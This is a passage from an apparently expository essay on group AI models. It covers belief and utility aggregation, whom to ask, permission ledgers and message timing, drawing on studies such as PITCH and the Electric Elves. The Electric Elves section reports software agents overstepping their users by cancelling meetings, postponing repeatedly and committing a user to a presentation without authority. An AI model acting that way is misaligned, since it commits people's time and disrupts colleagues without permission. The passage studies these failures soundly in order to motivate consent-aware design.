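| Anna | 0.9 | +1 | −4 | +0.5 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −4 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Average belief, summed utilities | 0.5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If the assistant asks each of them whether to book the meeting, both will say yes. But whatever the director does, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 4, so the total is −3 at any probability.

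Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values victory at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement spurious when people reach it for conflicting reasons. He describes a poor country with old traditions whose citizens all want a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because it expects the bridge to sweep away the old way of life. The other wants to keep the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a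 reason to build it.

The conflict in the table is an instance of a general result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form a common belief from the members' beliefs and common values from the members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member thinks another is better. They proved that the group's beliefs must then be those of one member. Mongin later proved a related theorem, in which the group must adopt either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities, and cannot satisfy a stricter version of the Pareto principle at all. In the budget example, adopting Anna's belief isn't enough to make the meeting worthwhile. At her 90%, she expects +0.5 and Ben would expect −3.5, so her utilities would also have to count more than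 seven times as much as his.

One response is to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to options whose probabilities everybody agrees on. The group's beliefs and utilities must then each be a weighted combination of the members', which is the method in the table's last row. They claim that the duellists' agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, but not that somebody should stop it. An assistant could take the same attitude to the meeting. It shouldn't treat two yeses as enough reason to propose the meeting, but it needn't refuse to book it.

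A better step is to ask why each of them wants to meet. Anna favours the meeting only if the director is more than 80% likely to come, and Ben only if she is less than 20% likely to. Once they agree on how likely she is to come, at least one of them will oppose the meeting. The assistant can bring them to a shared belief by saying that they seem to expect different people, or by finding out whether the director is coming. Ben may not want the others to know why he hopes she stays away, so the assistant should be careful what it reveals.

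### Why averaging beliefs can go wrong

Averaging the members' probabilities also has problems. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then states the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Somebody who drew a white ball will say 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 0.1, the average is 0.1. But an observer can work out from these answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

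This can happen whenever members have private information and the assistant sees only how confident they are. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. An assistant will therefore often do better by getting members to share what they know than by averaging their guesses.

The average also depends on when the assistant takes it. Suppose Anna gives the director's attendance a probability of 0.9 and Dev gives it 0.5, and then evidence arrives that is three times as likely if she is coming as if she isn't. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.875, while updating each belief first and then averaging gives 0.857. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under some modest further conditions, a group that ranks options by expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule has to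 combine beliefs geometrically, while still adding utilities. With two equally weighted people, this means taking the square root of the product of their odds. Anna's odds are 9 and Dev's are 1, so the combined odds are 3, or a probability of 0.75. After the evidence, the result is 0.9 in either order.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at the problem from the point of view of people who are deciding whether to share a machine. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked which policies are efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, when each person judges by their own beliefs. He proved that an efficient machine must evaluate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and must shift its priorities over time.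 Each person's priority is

starting weight × the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed

The machine then chooses the action with the highest sum of priority times expected utility.

Critch illustrates this with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from a split. If both start with a weight of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05. Giving Alice all of it then has a weighted value of 13.5, compared with 10 for a split. A robot with fixed weights would split the cake whatever the colour or, if the weights were unequal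 enough, always give it to the same person.

The policy works like a bet that both of them are glad to take. Once the robot has seen the cake, though, their utilities add up to 30, and a split would have given 40. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious, and Critch's condition requires the machine to act on it. The same is true of the budget meeting. With equal starting weights, an efficient assistant would book it, and would still book it after the director confirmed that she was coming. Ben would then have lost his bet, so Anna's priority would be nine times his, and the weighted value of booking would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5.

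Mongin and Pivato describe a choice between judging a decision by what people expect beforehand and judging it by how they fare afterwards. If everyone has the same probabilities, a group can do both. Critch's argument for judging beforehand is strong in the case he assumes, where two parties have negotiated over a machine, know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Members of a group chat have usually done none of this. Suppose Anna gives a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.4 to each of five events that then happen. Under his rule, Anna's priority relative to Ben's doubles each time, so if they started equal, his wishes now have a thirty-second of the weight of hers. The assistant would interrupt him more readily because he predicted the events less well. An office assistant would do better to trust the better forecaster about facts and leave the weights on people's wishes alone, even if it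 misses some bets that both would have accepted.

Critch also lists problems his result leaves open. A policy that serves only Alice is also efficient, so the starting weights have to come from bargaining. Each person must do at least as well as they would without an agreement. People may also lie about their beliefs and utilities to get a better deal.

### Learning the goals of people who may mislead

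Critch's machine is given each person's preferences, but an assistant in a chat has to find them out. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced these games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant learns by watching and asking while it helps, and the person may deliberately teach it. LookOut's question about an appointment would be one move in such a game. Anna has good reason to answer honestly, because a better-informed assistant can help her more.

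With several people, each may gain by misleading the assistant. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), each person first chooses among options, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own. Suppose Anna prefers Thursday to Friday by 0.3 and Chloe prefers Friday by 0.5. If both report honestly, an assistant that adds up their preferences will choose Friday. If Anna claims 0.6, it will choose Thursday, so Chloe has a reason to claim 1.0. If everybody claims the maximum, the assistant learns which day each person prefers but not how strongly.

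*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how hard it is to stop members from misstating their preferences. Broadly, if each person is to have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, the only possible methods are those that choose between two outcomes, those in which one person decides, and random mixtures of these. A majority vote between Thursday and Friday is therefore safe, but somebody has to pick the two days. If Wednesday is also an option, a member may vote for their second choice to keep out their third.

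Fickinger and colleagues also show that when a robot learns by fitting its policy to the average of what people do, a common method, a computer can quickly find the misleading behaviour that would benefit a person most. Suppose an assistant estimates how many reminders a day three people want from how they behave. Two want 2 and Ben wants 5, so the honest average is 3. If Ben behaves as if he wanted 11, the average becomes 5. The researchers compare such exaggeration to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it many extreme messages. An assistant that infers a group's wishes from the chat has the same weakness, because whoever writes most often and most forcefully will seem to want the most.

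Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from behaviour that has consequences for the person. If Ben had to live with 11 reminders a day for a week before the assistant set the group's rate, he would have a good reason to be honest. They prove that lying never benefits people who care enough about these direct consequences compared with what the robot does later. Weaker consequences also help. In a vote among three people with three options, someone can gain by lying in a third of the possible cases when the vote has no other effect, but in only a ninth when a voter's own choice matters to them as much as the outcome.

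For a group assistant, therefore, Anna keeping Thursday at ten free in her calendar is better evidence of her interest than her vote in a poll. But keeping an hour free is much harder for some people than for others, so the assistant could mistake a full calendar for a lack of interest.

### Five rules for speaking up

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to post a draft appointment for Thursday to the whole chat. Everyone agrees on the facts, and Ella is struggling to meet a deadline. The invented utilities are:

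| | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ella | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Post the draft | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

**Weighted sum.** With equal weights, the assistant should post. It would stay silent only if Ella's weight were more than eight times everyone else's. Harsanyi's theorem supports this rule, which takes account of how much each person gains or loses. But if the same thing happens every day, Ella loses out each time so that Anna can be helped, and the rule doesn't take into account that it is always Ella. It also rewards people for exaggerating their gains or losses.

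**Veto.** If any member can block a message, Chloe, Dev or Ella will probably block this one. A veto protects everybody from messages that leave them worse off, and the assistant doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's. But almost every message takes a little of some reader's attention. If each member independently has a 10% chance of objecting, a message goes through 59% of the time with five people and 12% of the time with twenty. The rule also treats silence as harmless, although Anna loses 0.7 when the assistant says nothing and can't veto that. A veto also would not have stopped the budget meeting that Anna and Ben both wanted for opposite reasons. Vetoes are better suited to actions that are hard to undo than to ordinary messages.

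**Protecting the worst-off.** The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know which position in society they would have should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. By this rule, the assistant should stay silent in the chat, because posting would lower Ella from 0.2 to 0.1. The rule prevents a struggling member from being made worse off to benefit the others. The drawback is that her loss of 0.1 outweighs a net gain of 0.8 for the other four, and would outweigh a gain of any size.

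The rule also needs more information than the sum does. If Ella's utilities were really 0.7 and 0.6, she would lose the same amount from the message, but Anna would be the worst-off member under silence, so the assistant should post. The assistant therefore has to know how well off each person is as well as what a message would change, and members have a reason to look overworked. Mongin and Pivato mention a compromise that averages the sum and the lowest utility, which gives 1.5 for silence and 1.8 for posting.

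**Roles.** *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an assistant whose users have different levels of authority, with each user's weight set by someone outside the system. When requests conflict, the assistant may not satisfy a junior user at a senior user's expense. This rule suits workplaces, where people already know who decides what, and people can easily check whether the assistant followed it. If Ben is in charge of the meeting, the assistant should post the draft.

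The paper tests whether models comply with such a policy and leaves general ways of combining preferences to future work. Rules of precedence settle conflicts between requests, but nobody has requested an unprompted message, so the assistant still has to guess what Ben wants. It may put a faint preference of his above a serious burden on Ella. Being in charge of the budget doesn't obviously entitle him to her attention. Many groups, such as friends planning a trip, have no ranks.

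The members could choose a rule themselves, for example that the assistant speaks only when addressed, except to correct a date or a time. They know things about each other that the assistant doesn't, and they can predict its behaviour better if they wrote its rule. They may also agree on a rule more easily than on a particular meeting, because nobody knows yet whom the rule will favour.

However, choosing a rule raises the same questions. Four members could outvote Ella and let the assistant post at any time. The loudest members may write the rule, and others may accept a default without reading it. Members who join later have had no say. A group can reduce these problems by giving the rule an expiry date and letting each member limit the messages they receive. Critch warns that people who can't agree on how to share a machine may each get their own. In the chat, that would mean five private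 assistants negotiating over Thursday at ten, each acting for one member.

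## Whom to ask, and whose permission is needed

A group's assistant will often lack a fact that one of the members could supply, however the group weighs its members' wishes. With a single user, the assistant only has to decide whether to ask, but with a group it must also choose whom to ask. A question to one member can keep the others waiting or reveal something private to them.

### Choosing an addressee

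Suppose the assistant could put the budget meeting in the shared calendar, but it doesn't know whether the finance director has agreed to Thursday and thinks there is a 50% chance that she has. With the same utilities as in Anna's appointment, a perfect answer is worth 0.35.

Anna works closely with the director and has a 90% chance of knowing, but she is busy, so asking her carries a penalty of 0.2. Ben has only a 50% chance of knowing, but he is already following the chat, so asking him carries a penalty of 0.05. Asking all five members carries an average penalty of 0.1 per person.

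| Plan | Chance of an answer | Value of the answer | Cost of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Anna | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.20 | 0.115 |
| Ask Ben | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Ask all five at once | At most 1 | At most 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 at best |
| Ask Ben, then Anna if he doesn't know | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.15 | 0.183 |

If the assistant can ask only one person, it should ask Ben, although Anna is much more likely to know. If it can ask twice, it should ask Ben first, and Anna only if he doesn't know. In general, it should rank people by their chance of knowing divided by the cost of asking them, and ask the highest first. This ratio is 10 for Ben and 4.5 for Anna. The assistant should stop asking when the next person's chance of knowing, multiplied by 0.35, is less than the cost of asking them.

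The calculation assumes that people who know the answer give it correctly and immediately, that Ben's knowledge is independent of Anna's, and that only the person asked reads the question. It also measures Anna's time and Ben's on the same scale, which is a choice about fairness, as the previous section showed. If the assistant always starts with whoever is easiest to interrupt, Ben will answer most of its questions.

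The choice of whom to ask also depends on whether people admit when they don't know. If Ben guesses instead, his answers are right 75% of the time, and the assistant can't tell which ones are guesses. His answer is then worth 0.1625, for a net value of 0.1125, so Anna becomes the slightly better choice.

Some questions, such as who is free on Thursday at ten, have a separate answer for each member. Here the assistant should start with the person most likely to rule the time out. If there is a 50% chance that Chloe can't come and the group won't meet without her, then by asking her first, the assistant avoids having to ask the other four half the time.

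### When everyone leaves it to someone else

The assistant could instead post the question in the chat without naming anybody. Suppose all five members know the answer, and each would gain 0.07, a fifth of 0.35, if the group had it. The effort of typing a reply reduces the replier's gain by 0.035. Each member would reply if nobody else were going to, but would prefer that somebody else reply.

If all five reason alike, each replies with a probability that makes replying and staying silent equally good for the others. This happens when the chance that the other four all stay silent is 0.035/0.07, or one half. Each member then stays silent 84% of the time, and all five do so 42% of the time. The question would go unanswered 25% of the time with two members and 48% with twenty. A larger audience makes a reply less likely, even though every member knows the answer.

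If reading the question lowers the value by 0.03 for each member, the open question has a net value of about 0.03, after counting the time spent typing replies. The same message with Ben's name is worth about 0.17 if he always replies when someone names him. The numbers are invented, and colleagues who feel responsible for one another will answer more often than in this example. But adding a name adds no burden, so the assistant should do it whenever one person's answer is enough.

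### The Electric Elves

A named person may still fail to reply, and then everyone who depends on the answer has to wait. Scerri and colleagues met this problem daily with the Electric Elves, their research group's software agents. Each member had an agent called Friday, whose hardest decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Friday had some evidence, such as the user's location from a GPS device. The user usually knew better but might not be near a computer to answer.

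At each decision, the first version of Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked its user what to do, and asked whether it should handle such cases alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (branching series of tests), one to choose an action and the other to determine whether to consult the user.

When the second tree called for the user's decision, Friday waited for it indefinitely. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and wasted their time, because no word came from the missing person's agent. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. The results were better at first, but once the agents were running around the clock, four failures stood out:

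- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from a few examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The time limit kept colleagues from waiting endlessly, but it left the decision to an agent that had no more information than it had five minutes earlier. Each five-minute postponement followed a rule that the agent had learned correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to those attending.

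### Asking with a deadline

Planned sequences replaced the fixed limit. Scerri and colleagues call them transfer-of-control strategies, and each one specifies who may decide, for how long, and what happens if no decision comes. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the user for five minutes, then decide alone", and D is a step that gives more time to decide, such as postponing the meeting.

The value of a strategy is the expected quality of the decision minus the penalties for waiting and for any rearrangement. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 4. The meeting starts in ten minutes. Waiting carries no penalty until then and a penalty of 2 a minute afterwards, and postponing the meeting by 15 minutes carries a penalty of 1. These numbers are invented, but the average reply times are the ones the researchers used, which were five minutes when the user was at a workstation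 and an hour when Friday had to reach them on a handheld computer.

| Strategy | User at a workstation | User on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | 8.6 | −91.6 |
| Ask, then decide alone when the meeting is due to start | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Ask, postpone once when the meeting is due to start, then decide alone if there is still no reply | 9.8 | 5.2 |

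Asking without a deadline works well for the first user but very badly for the second. The researchers found the same pattern in their own estimates. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking before deciding alone scored 41.9. When the user was away from the department, adding a postponement to the last strategy lowered its score from 31.4 to 28.0, because the extra time was unlikely to bring a reply.

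Friday should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the expected gain from the user's better judgment. As with the time limits on alerts, a deadline helps when that loss starts to grow faster, for instance once people are sitting in the room.

The new agents planned with a Markov decision process, which took into account the user's possible future movements and replies. Each postponement of a meeting carried a larger penalty than the last, and the agents could not postpone a fourth time. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays without asking. The agents also chose the presenter for five of seven research meetings on their own and left the other two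 choices to a person.

None of the four failures happened again. The remaining errors were typically small, such as consulting the user a few minutes earlier than necessary, and group members sent few e-mails about delays. This is good evidence that the new version was better than the old one. But the researchers were among its users, and they didn't compare it with a group without agents. Some users also disliked having their location posted on a web page, and some arrived a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

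The full planner wasn't always necessary. For choosing presenters, three lines of code that asked the team leader and then decided alone closed the bidding within hours of when the planner did, because the situation hardly changed from week to week.

The approach extends to cases with several people or agents to ask. In simulations with 3 to 25 people or agents who could make a decision, the best plan transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. If waiting did little harm, it was usually best to leave the decision with the best-qualified person or agent. If the harm grew quickly, it was best to consult that person or agent briefly and then take the decision back. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes a later design that puts this reasoning into a mobile agent, a program that moves around the group until it gets a person's input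 or decides alone. The paper reports initial results with many drones and a few people.

The 2002 model considers one decision at a time, so it misses two effects that matter in a chat. First, sending many questions to the best-informed member makes a prompt answer to any of them less likely. Second, an agent may decide not to ask its user because another agent will probably postpone the meeting anyway. If every agent does this, nobody gets asked, just as a chat message can go unanswered when each member expects someone else to reply.

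### Keeping permission apart from probability

The agent that volunteered Tambe for a presentation had misjudged what he wanted. A better estimate of his wishes would have prevented that mistake, but would not have given the agent authority to commit his time.

Tang and colleagues therefore keep two records. One holds the assistant's beliefs, including its estimate of how willing Anna is to give permission. The other is a ledger of the permission she has given, listing the objects, purposes and actions it covers and when it expires. Only a verified act of consent, a change in its scope or a withdrawal can alter the ledger, however likely it is that she wants something.

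This changes the value of asking. In the earlier example, sending the invitations is worth 1.0 if Anna wants them sent and −5 if she doesn't. If the assistant is 99% sure she does, sending has an expected utility of 0.94. A perfect answer would add only 0.06, less than the 0.15 lost by asking, so by Horvitz's calculation the assistant should send them.

If the ledger contains no permission to send, the assistant's best option without asking is to do nothing, which is worth about 0.31. Asking is then worth about 0.69, provided that Anna agrees if and only if she wants the invitations sent. The assistant would learn almost nothing about her goal from her answer, but a yes would permit it to send them.

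Tang and colleagues suggest separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. Anna might let the assistant draft appointments for budget meetings until the end of the quarter without letting it invite anyone. Finer levels protect her better but burden her with more requests. If she approves ten a day, she may stop reading them, and the ledger will record consent she gave without thinking.

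### Did mixed-initiative research leave consent out?

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses the term "activation problem" for the question of whether, when and how a system should act. In his view, work on mixed-initiative interaction, delegation and related subjects explains parts of the problem, but none of this work ties the decision to act to continuing authorisation and accountability.

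Ferreira's remedy is a mandate, a record of what a person has authorised, which that person creates by their own act and can withdraw. The system has to translate the mandate into commitments, limits and priorities, and it can get this step wrong even if it does everything well afterwards. "Take care of my travel" might become a standing task to book trips, a spending cap and a preference for punctual trains. Ferreira wants designers to keep these elements separate, so that the mandate doesn't get absorbed into a reward function and consent isn't treated as one more learned preference.

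None of the twelve principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper concerns whether a system is entitled to take an action. LookOut hardly needed such a principle because it only drafted appointments for its user to save, but an assistant that sends invitations does need one.

This criticism is less fair to research on teams. Users of the Electric Elves could set firm limits on their agents, each called Friday, such as forbidding them to move meetings to lunchtime or to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. But Friday could do anything its user hadn't ruled out, and the limits served only that user. When Friday decided whether to postpone a meeting, it took the inconvenience to the other attendees into account but didn't need their agreement.

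Ferreira offers a theory but no experiments. The theory gives a good reason to build the limits in, but there is no evidence about how much useful help people would lose or how many extra questions they would have to answer.

### Who can authorise an action that affects everyone

In Ferreira's framework, authority can shrink but never grow when one party passes it to another. Anna can let the assistant change her own calendar, but she can't give it authority over Chloe's, because she has none herself. When several parties set firm limits, the assistant may do only what all of them allow. If their preferences conflict, it needs an explicit rule for settling the conflict and may not quietly average them.

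These rules work well once it is clear whose limits count. Ferreira counts the limits of the assistant's principal, anyone who passes authority along to it, and outside authorities whose constraints apply. He says a principal can't consent on behalf of other people in a chat, such as colleagues, relatives, visitors or bystanders, and he treats their position as an open problem.

Permission becomes a problem as soon as the assistant reads the chat, before it does anything else. If Anna adds her own assistant, it reads what Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella write and uses their messages to estimate goals. Anna can permit it to read her messages, but the others haven't agreed to let it read theirs. A shared assistant avoids this problem only if everyone in the chat accepted it, including people who joined later.

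If the assistant needed everybody's permission for everything, it would usually be unable to act. It can often avoid this by splitting a joint action into parts that can each be authorised by one person. It can offer a tentative calendar entry that each member accepts or declines. Whoever runs the budget meeting can approve its agenda. Moving Chloe's other meeting requires her permission and perhaps that of the people she was going to meet. If the assistant sends the finance director a record of the discussion, it can leave out the messages of anyone who refuses permission.

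Some actions can't be split into parts that each member approves separately, such as posting a recording of a call in which all five speak. For these, the assistant needs everyone's agreement or a rule that the group accepted beforehand. The rule should say who can suspend it. I would let any one member do so, because pausing usually does less harm than posting a recording against someone's wishes.

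Silence is weak evidence of agreement. Suppose the assistant writes that it will book the meeting in an hour unless somebody objects, and each of the five members independently has a 50% chance of seeing the message in time. The chance that all five see it is about 3%. Even a typed "sure" from Anna is ambiguous in a group chat, because she may be answering Ben, so the assistant should record her permission only when she is clearly replying to its request.

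### What a question gives away

Asking in the open chat adds the reader cost. If that cost is 0.03 for each of the other four people, the net value of the message to Anna about the director falls from 0.115 to −0.005, not counting the benefit of everyone learning the answer together.

A question also reveals what the assistant already knows. "Chloe, could you move your clinic appointment?" tells the whole group about the appointment. Tang and colleagues count loss of privacy separately from interruption, which is necessary in a group because a question that takes two seconds to read can still do lasting harm. Asking a group therefore isn't always a cautious middle option between acting and doing nothing.

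The audience can change the answer too. Suppose Anna is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to let the assistant share her notes. If she is willing, she says yes 95% of the time. If she is unwilling, she says yes 10% of the time in private, but 60% of the time in front of Ben, her manager. The probability that she is willing is then about 90% after a private yes, but only about 61% after a public one. The assistant should therefore ask for personal permission privately, even if the ledger records both answers as consent.

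Even when the assistant asks each member privately, what it does next can reveal their answers. If a group is choosing a day and the assistant announces that one person has refused Thursday, the others may guess who. It can instead say that Thursday doesn't work and propose Friday, without saying how many people objected.

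## What tests in group conversations show

The thresholds for Anna's group came from invented numbers, so they show what the calculation implies but not whether its assumptions fit real people. Experiments can check two of those assumptions, namely that an assistant can tell when to stay silent a little longer and that it can combine the members' wishes into one basis for a decision.

The most direct test is PITCH. Wang and colleagues built it from 35 typed chats, each 15 to 25 minutes long, among the 89 people whose message lengths gave the reading times above. For each of the 384 messages that an AI system could have added, the members marked the ideal turn and a window from the earliest turn at which the message was relevant to the last at which it was still useful. They chose alone first, then saw one another's choices and could change their own.

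Earlier tests mostly used invented chats or asked outsiders to read transcripts. Asking the participants is a clear improvement, because a transcript doesn't show when people would have welcomed information that nobody offered.

### How far members agree

For 77% of the messages, at least one turn was acceptable to every member of the group, so an assistant can satisfy everyone's limits whether it adds up utilities, allows vetoes or protects the worst-off member. The choice among these rules matters for the other 23%, where no turn was acceptable to everyone.

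The shared windows were narrow, with a median of three turns in chats with a median length of 52 turns. All members chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. Wang and colleagues mention a suggestion about snacks that some members placed where food first came up and others placed much later, when the topic returned.

This disagreement counts against looking for a single ideal moment for the group, but not against adding up members' utilities. Suppose Anna wants a message at turn 10 and would accept it from turn 8 to 13, while Chloe wants it at turn 30 and would accept it from 27 to 33. The average, turn 20, suits neither of them. If the assistant adds up their utilities for each turn, the total peaks near turn 10 and again near turn 30, and the assistant can pick the higher peak. The PITCH data can't be used to tell which peak is higher, because members marked when they wanted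 a message but not how much they wanted it.

Agreement is also likely to shrink as groups grow. One member's ideal turn fell inside another member's window 76% of the time, and it suited all the others 63% of the time, with fewer than two others on average. PITCH had no groups larger than four, but if each other member independently accepted a turn 76% of the time, one member's choice would suit everyone else about a third of the time in a group of five and 15% of the time in a group of eight. The true figures are probably higher, because some messages have an obvious place, such as straight after a question about a bus fare.

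Some of the agreement came from members seeing each other's choices. Before they saw them, one member's ideal turn fell inside another member's window only 68% of the time. An assistant in a live chat has to work with people who haven't seen each other's preferences.

### Deciding without knowing what comes next

Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 language models, in 28 configurations, and asked when to insert them. In the live condition, a model saw a recorded chat one turn at a time and answered yes or no at each turn, and its first yes was final. In another condition it could see five turns further before deciding, and in a third it saw the whole transcript. People recruited online did the live task too. The table shows how often each placement succeeded:

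| | Some member's ideal turn | Some member's window | Every member's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Outsiders, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Models, five turns further | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

The last column covers only the messages for which the members' windows overlapped.

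The drop from 57.8% to 19.0% shows that models can recognise a good place for a message when they have the full transcript. In a live conversation, they have only the turns so far. An assistant can get more context by waiting, but this can't close the whole 39-point gap. By turn 40, it is too late to send a message at turn 12, where a model with the full transcript could still insert it.

Five more turns raised the score by only 3.4 points. When a live model spoke too early, the nearest ideal turn was about 15 turns away on average, so five more turns were rarely enough to reach the moment the group wanted.

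Speaking too early was by far the most common error. Of the live placements, 46.4% came before any member's window had opened, and 1.0% came after every window had closed. On average, the models spoke 27% of the way through a chat, while the members placed the same messages about halfway through.

This is how an assistant would behave if it compared speaking now with never speaking. Since the members rejected hardly any messages, almost every message in PITCH was wanted at some point. An assistant that knows this and considers only those two options will speak at the first relevant turn. To do better, it has to compare speaking now with speaking later, as in the example of the alert that was more valuable if Anna's assistant held it for ten minutes.

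The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning behind the yes answers of the 13 models whose reasoning they could read. It classified 92.8% of the reasons as citing only the message's relevance to the current turn, 7.0% as arguing that the moment was right, and 0.14% (about six of 4,349) as considering waiting.

It probably understates how often the models considered waiting, because a model that considered it and chose it would have answered no. The models were also instructed to decide at each turn whether to insert the message now, without being told that they could still insert it later if they answered no. Explaining this in the prompt might improve the answers, and Wang and colleagues suggest testing different prompts.

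Small errors at each turn also add up when a model's first yes is final. Suppose the members' first window opens after 20 turns, and the model has a 3% chance of wrongly outputting yes at each one. The chance that it speaks too early is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A live assistant therefore needs a very low error rate at each turn, not just correct judgments on most turns.

The outsiders could earn a bonus for hitting a window, yet 39.7% of their placements were also too early. Their lead over the average model is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues give the outsiders' sample as both 192 and 331 placements, and even the larger number leaves a margin of error of about five points either way. The best live configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extra reasoning, reached 32.8%. Nobody tested the group's own members live, and they might do better than both the outsiders and the models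 because they would know their own plans.

PITCH also doesn't weigh errors by their consequences. In a typed chat, a hotel price that arrives four minutes early stays on the screen until somebody needs it, but one that arrives after the group has booked is useless. If speaking late is much worse than speaking early, an assistant should lean towards speaking early, although probably not by 11 turns on average.

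The recorded chats also continued as if nobody had read the added message, but in a live chat, that message might have answered a question before anybody asked it. Each judgment covers a single message, so the results don't show how burdensome several would be. The members judged with hindsight, which a live assistant doesn't have.

### A meeting assistant that raises its hand

Oh and colleagues had their speech agent, Jarvis, take part in live Zoom sessions in which 23 people discussed a research paper with a leader from the research team. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times, 85% of them within two turns of the problem, and only one of its statements was wrong. The task was narrow, and Jarvis could check every claim against the paper.

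In the first part of each session, Jarvis waited for a pause and then spoke. In the second, it raised a hand in Zoom and spoke only when the leader called on it. Asking with a raised hand disrupts the conversation little, because people can ignore it and keep following the discussion. Jarvis's average rating for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70 out of 5. Ten people preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended.

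The parts always came in the same order, so people may have rated the raised hand higher partly because they had got used to Jarvis. Because the leader gave the permission, the experiment also doesn't show whether the other members would have wanted to hear each correction.

Jarvis waited a median of 6.5 seconds for permission, and 133 seconds at the longest. It dropped nine corrections because nobody responded within a minute. In ten cases, the wait gave someone time to state the correct fact, but Jarvis repeated it anyway because it didn't check again before speaking.

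Sometimes Jarvis's pending answer appeared on the screen, and a participant read it and stated the fact first. This complicates the group threshold, which is calculated as if the assistant didn't affect the chance that somebody else will help. Here, displaying the answer increased that chance, and the group got the information without having to listen to Jarvis.

Oh and colleagues also varied Jarvis's patience. Jarvis decided to intervene 40 times when it could speak the first time it detected a problem, and 20 times when it had to detect the problem three times. People's ratings showed no clear preference, either because the difference matters little to them or because 23 people were too few to reveal one. At the end, 14 people thought Jarvis had intervened about the right amount, five thought it had intervened too much and four too little. Those last nine wanted opposite changes, so a single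 threshold would not satisfy them all. Some of them were in different meetings, though, so a separate threshold for each group might satisfy more of them.

One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly. The group formula includes the attention a message takes from readers and the burden of an unwanted message on the person being helped, but it leaves out the embarrassment a correct message can cause. If Ben misstates a budget figure in front of the finance director, the whole group gains from the correction, but Ben may still be worse off. Oh and colleagues suggest that having the assistant raise a hand lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment.

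### A private prompt that others notice

An assistant might avoid burdening the whole group by sending its help to one person. Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ChatMuse* with 18 people in six groups that talked face to face. One member of each group wore a headset that displayed suggestions of up to 50 words, such as a fact or an example of something to say. Reading 50 words takes about 13 seconds at a normal speed, while the others keep talking.

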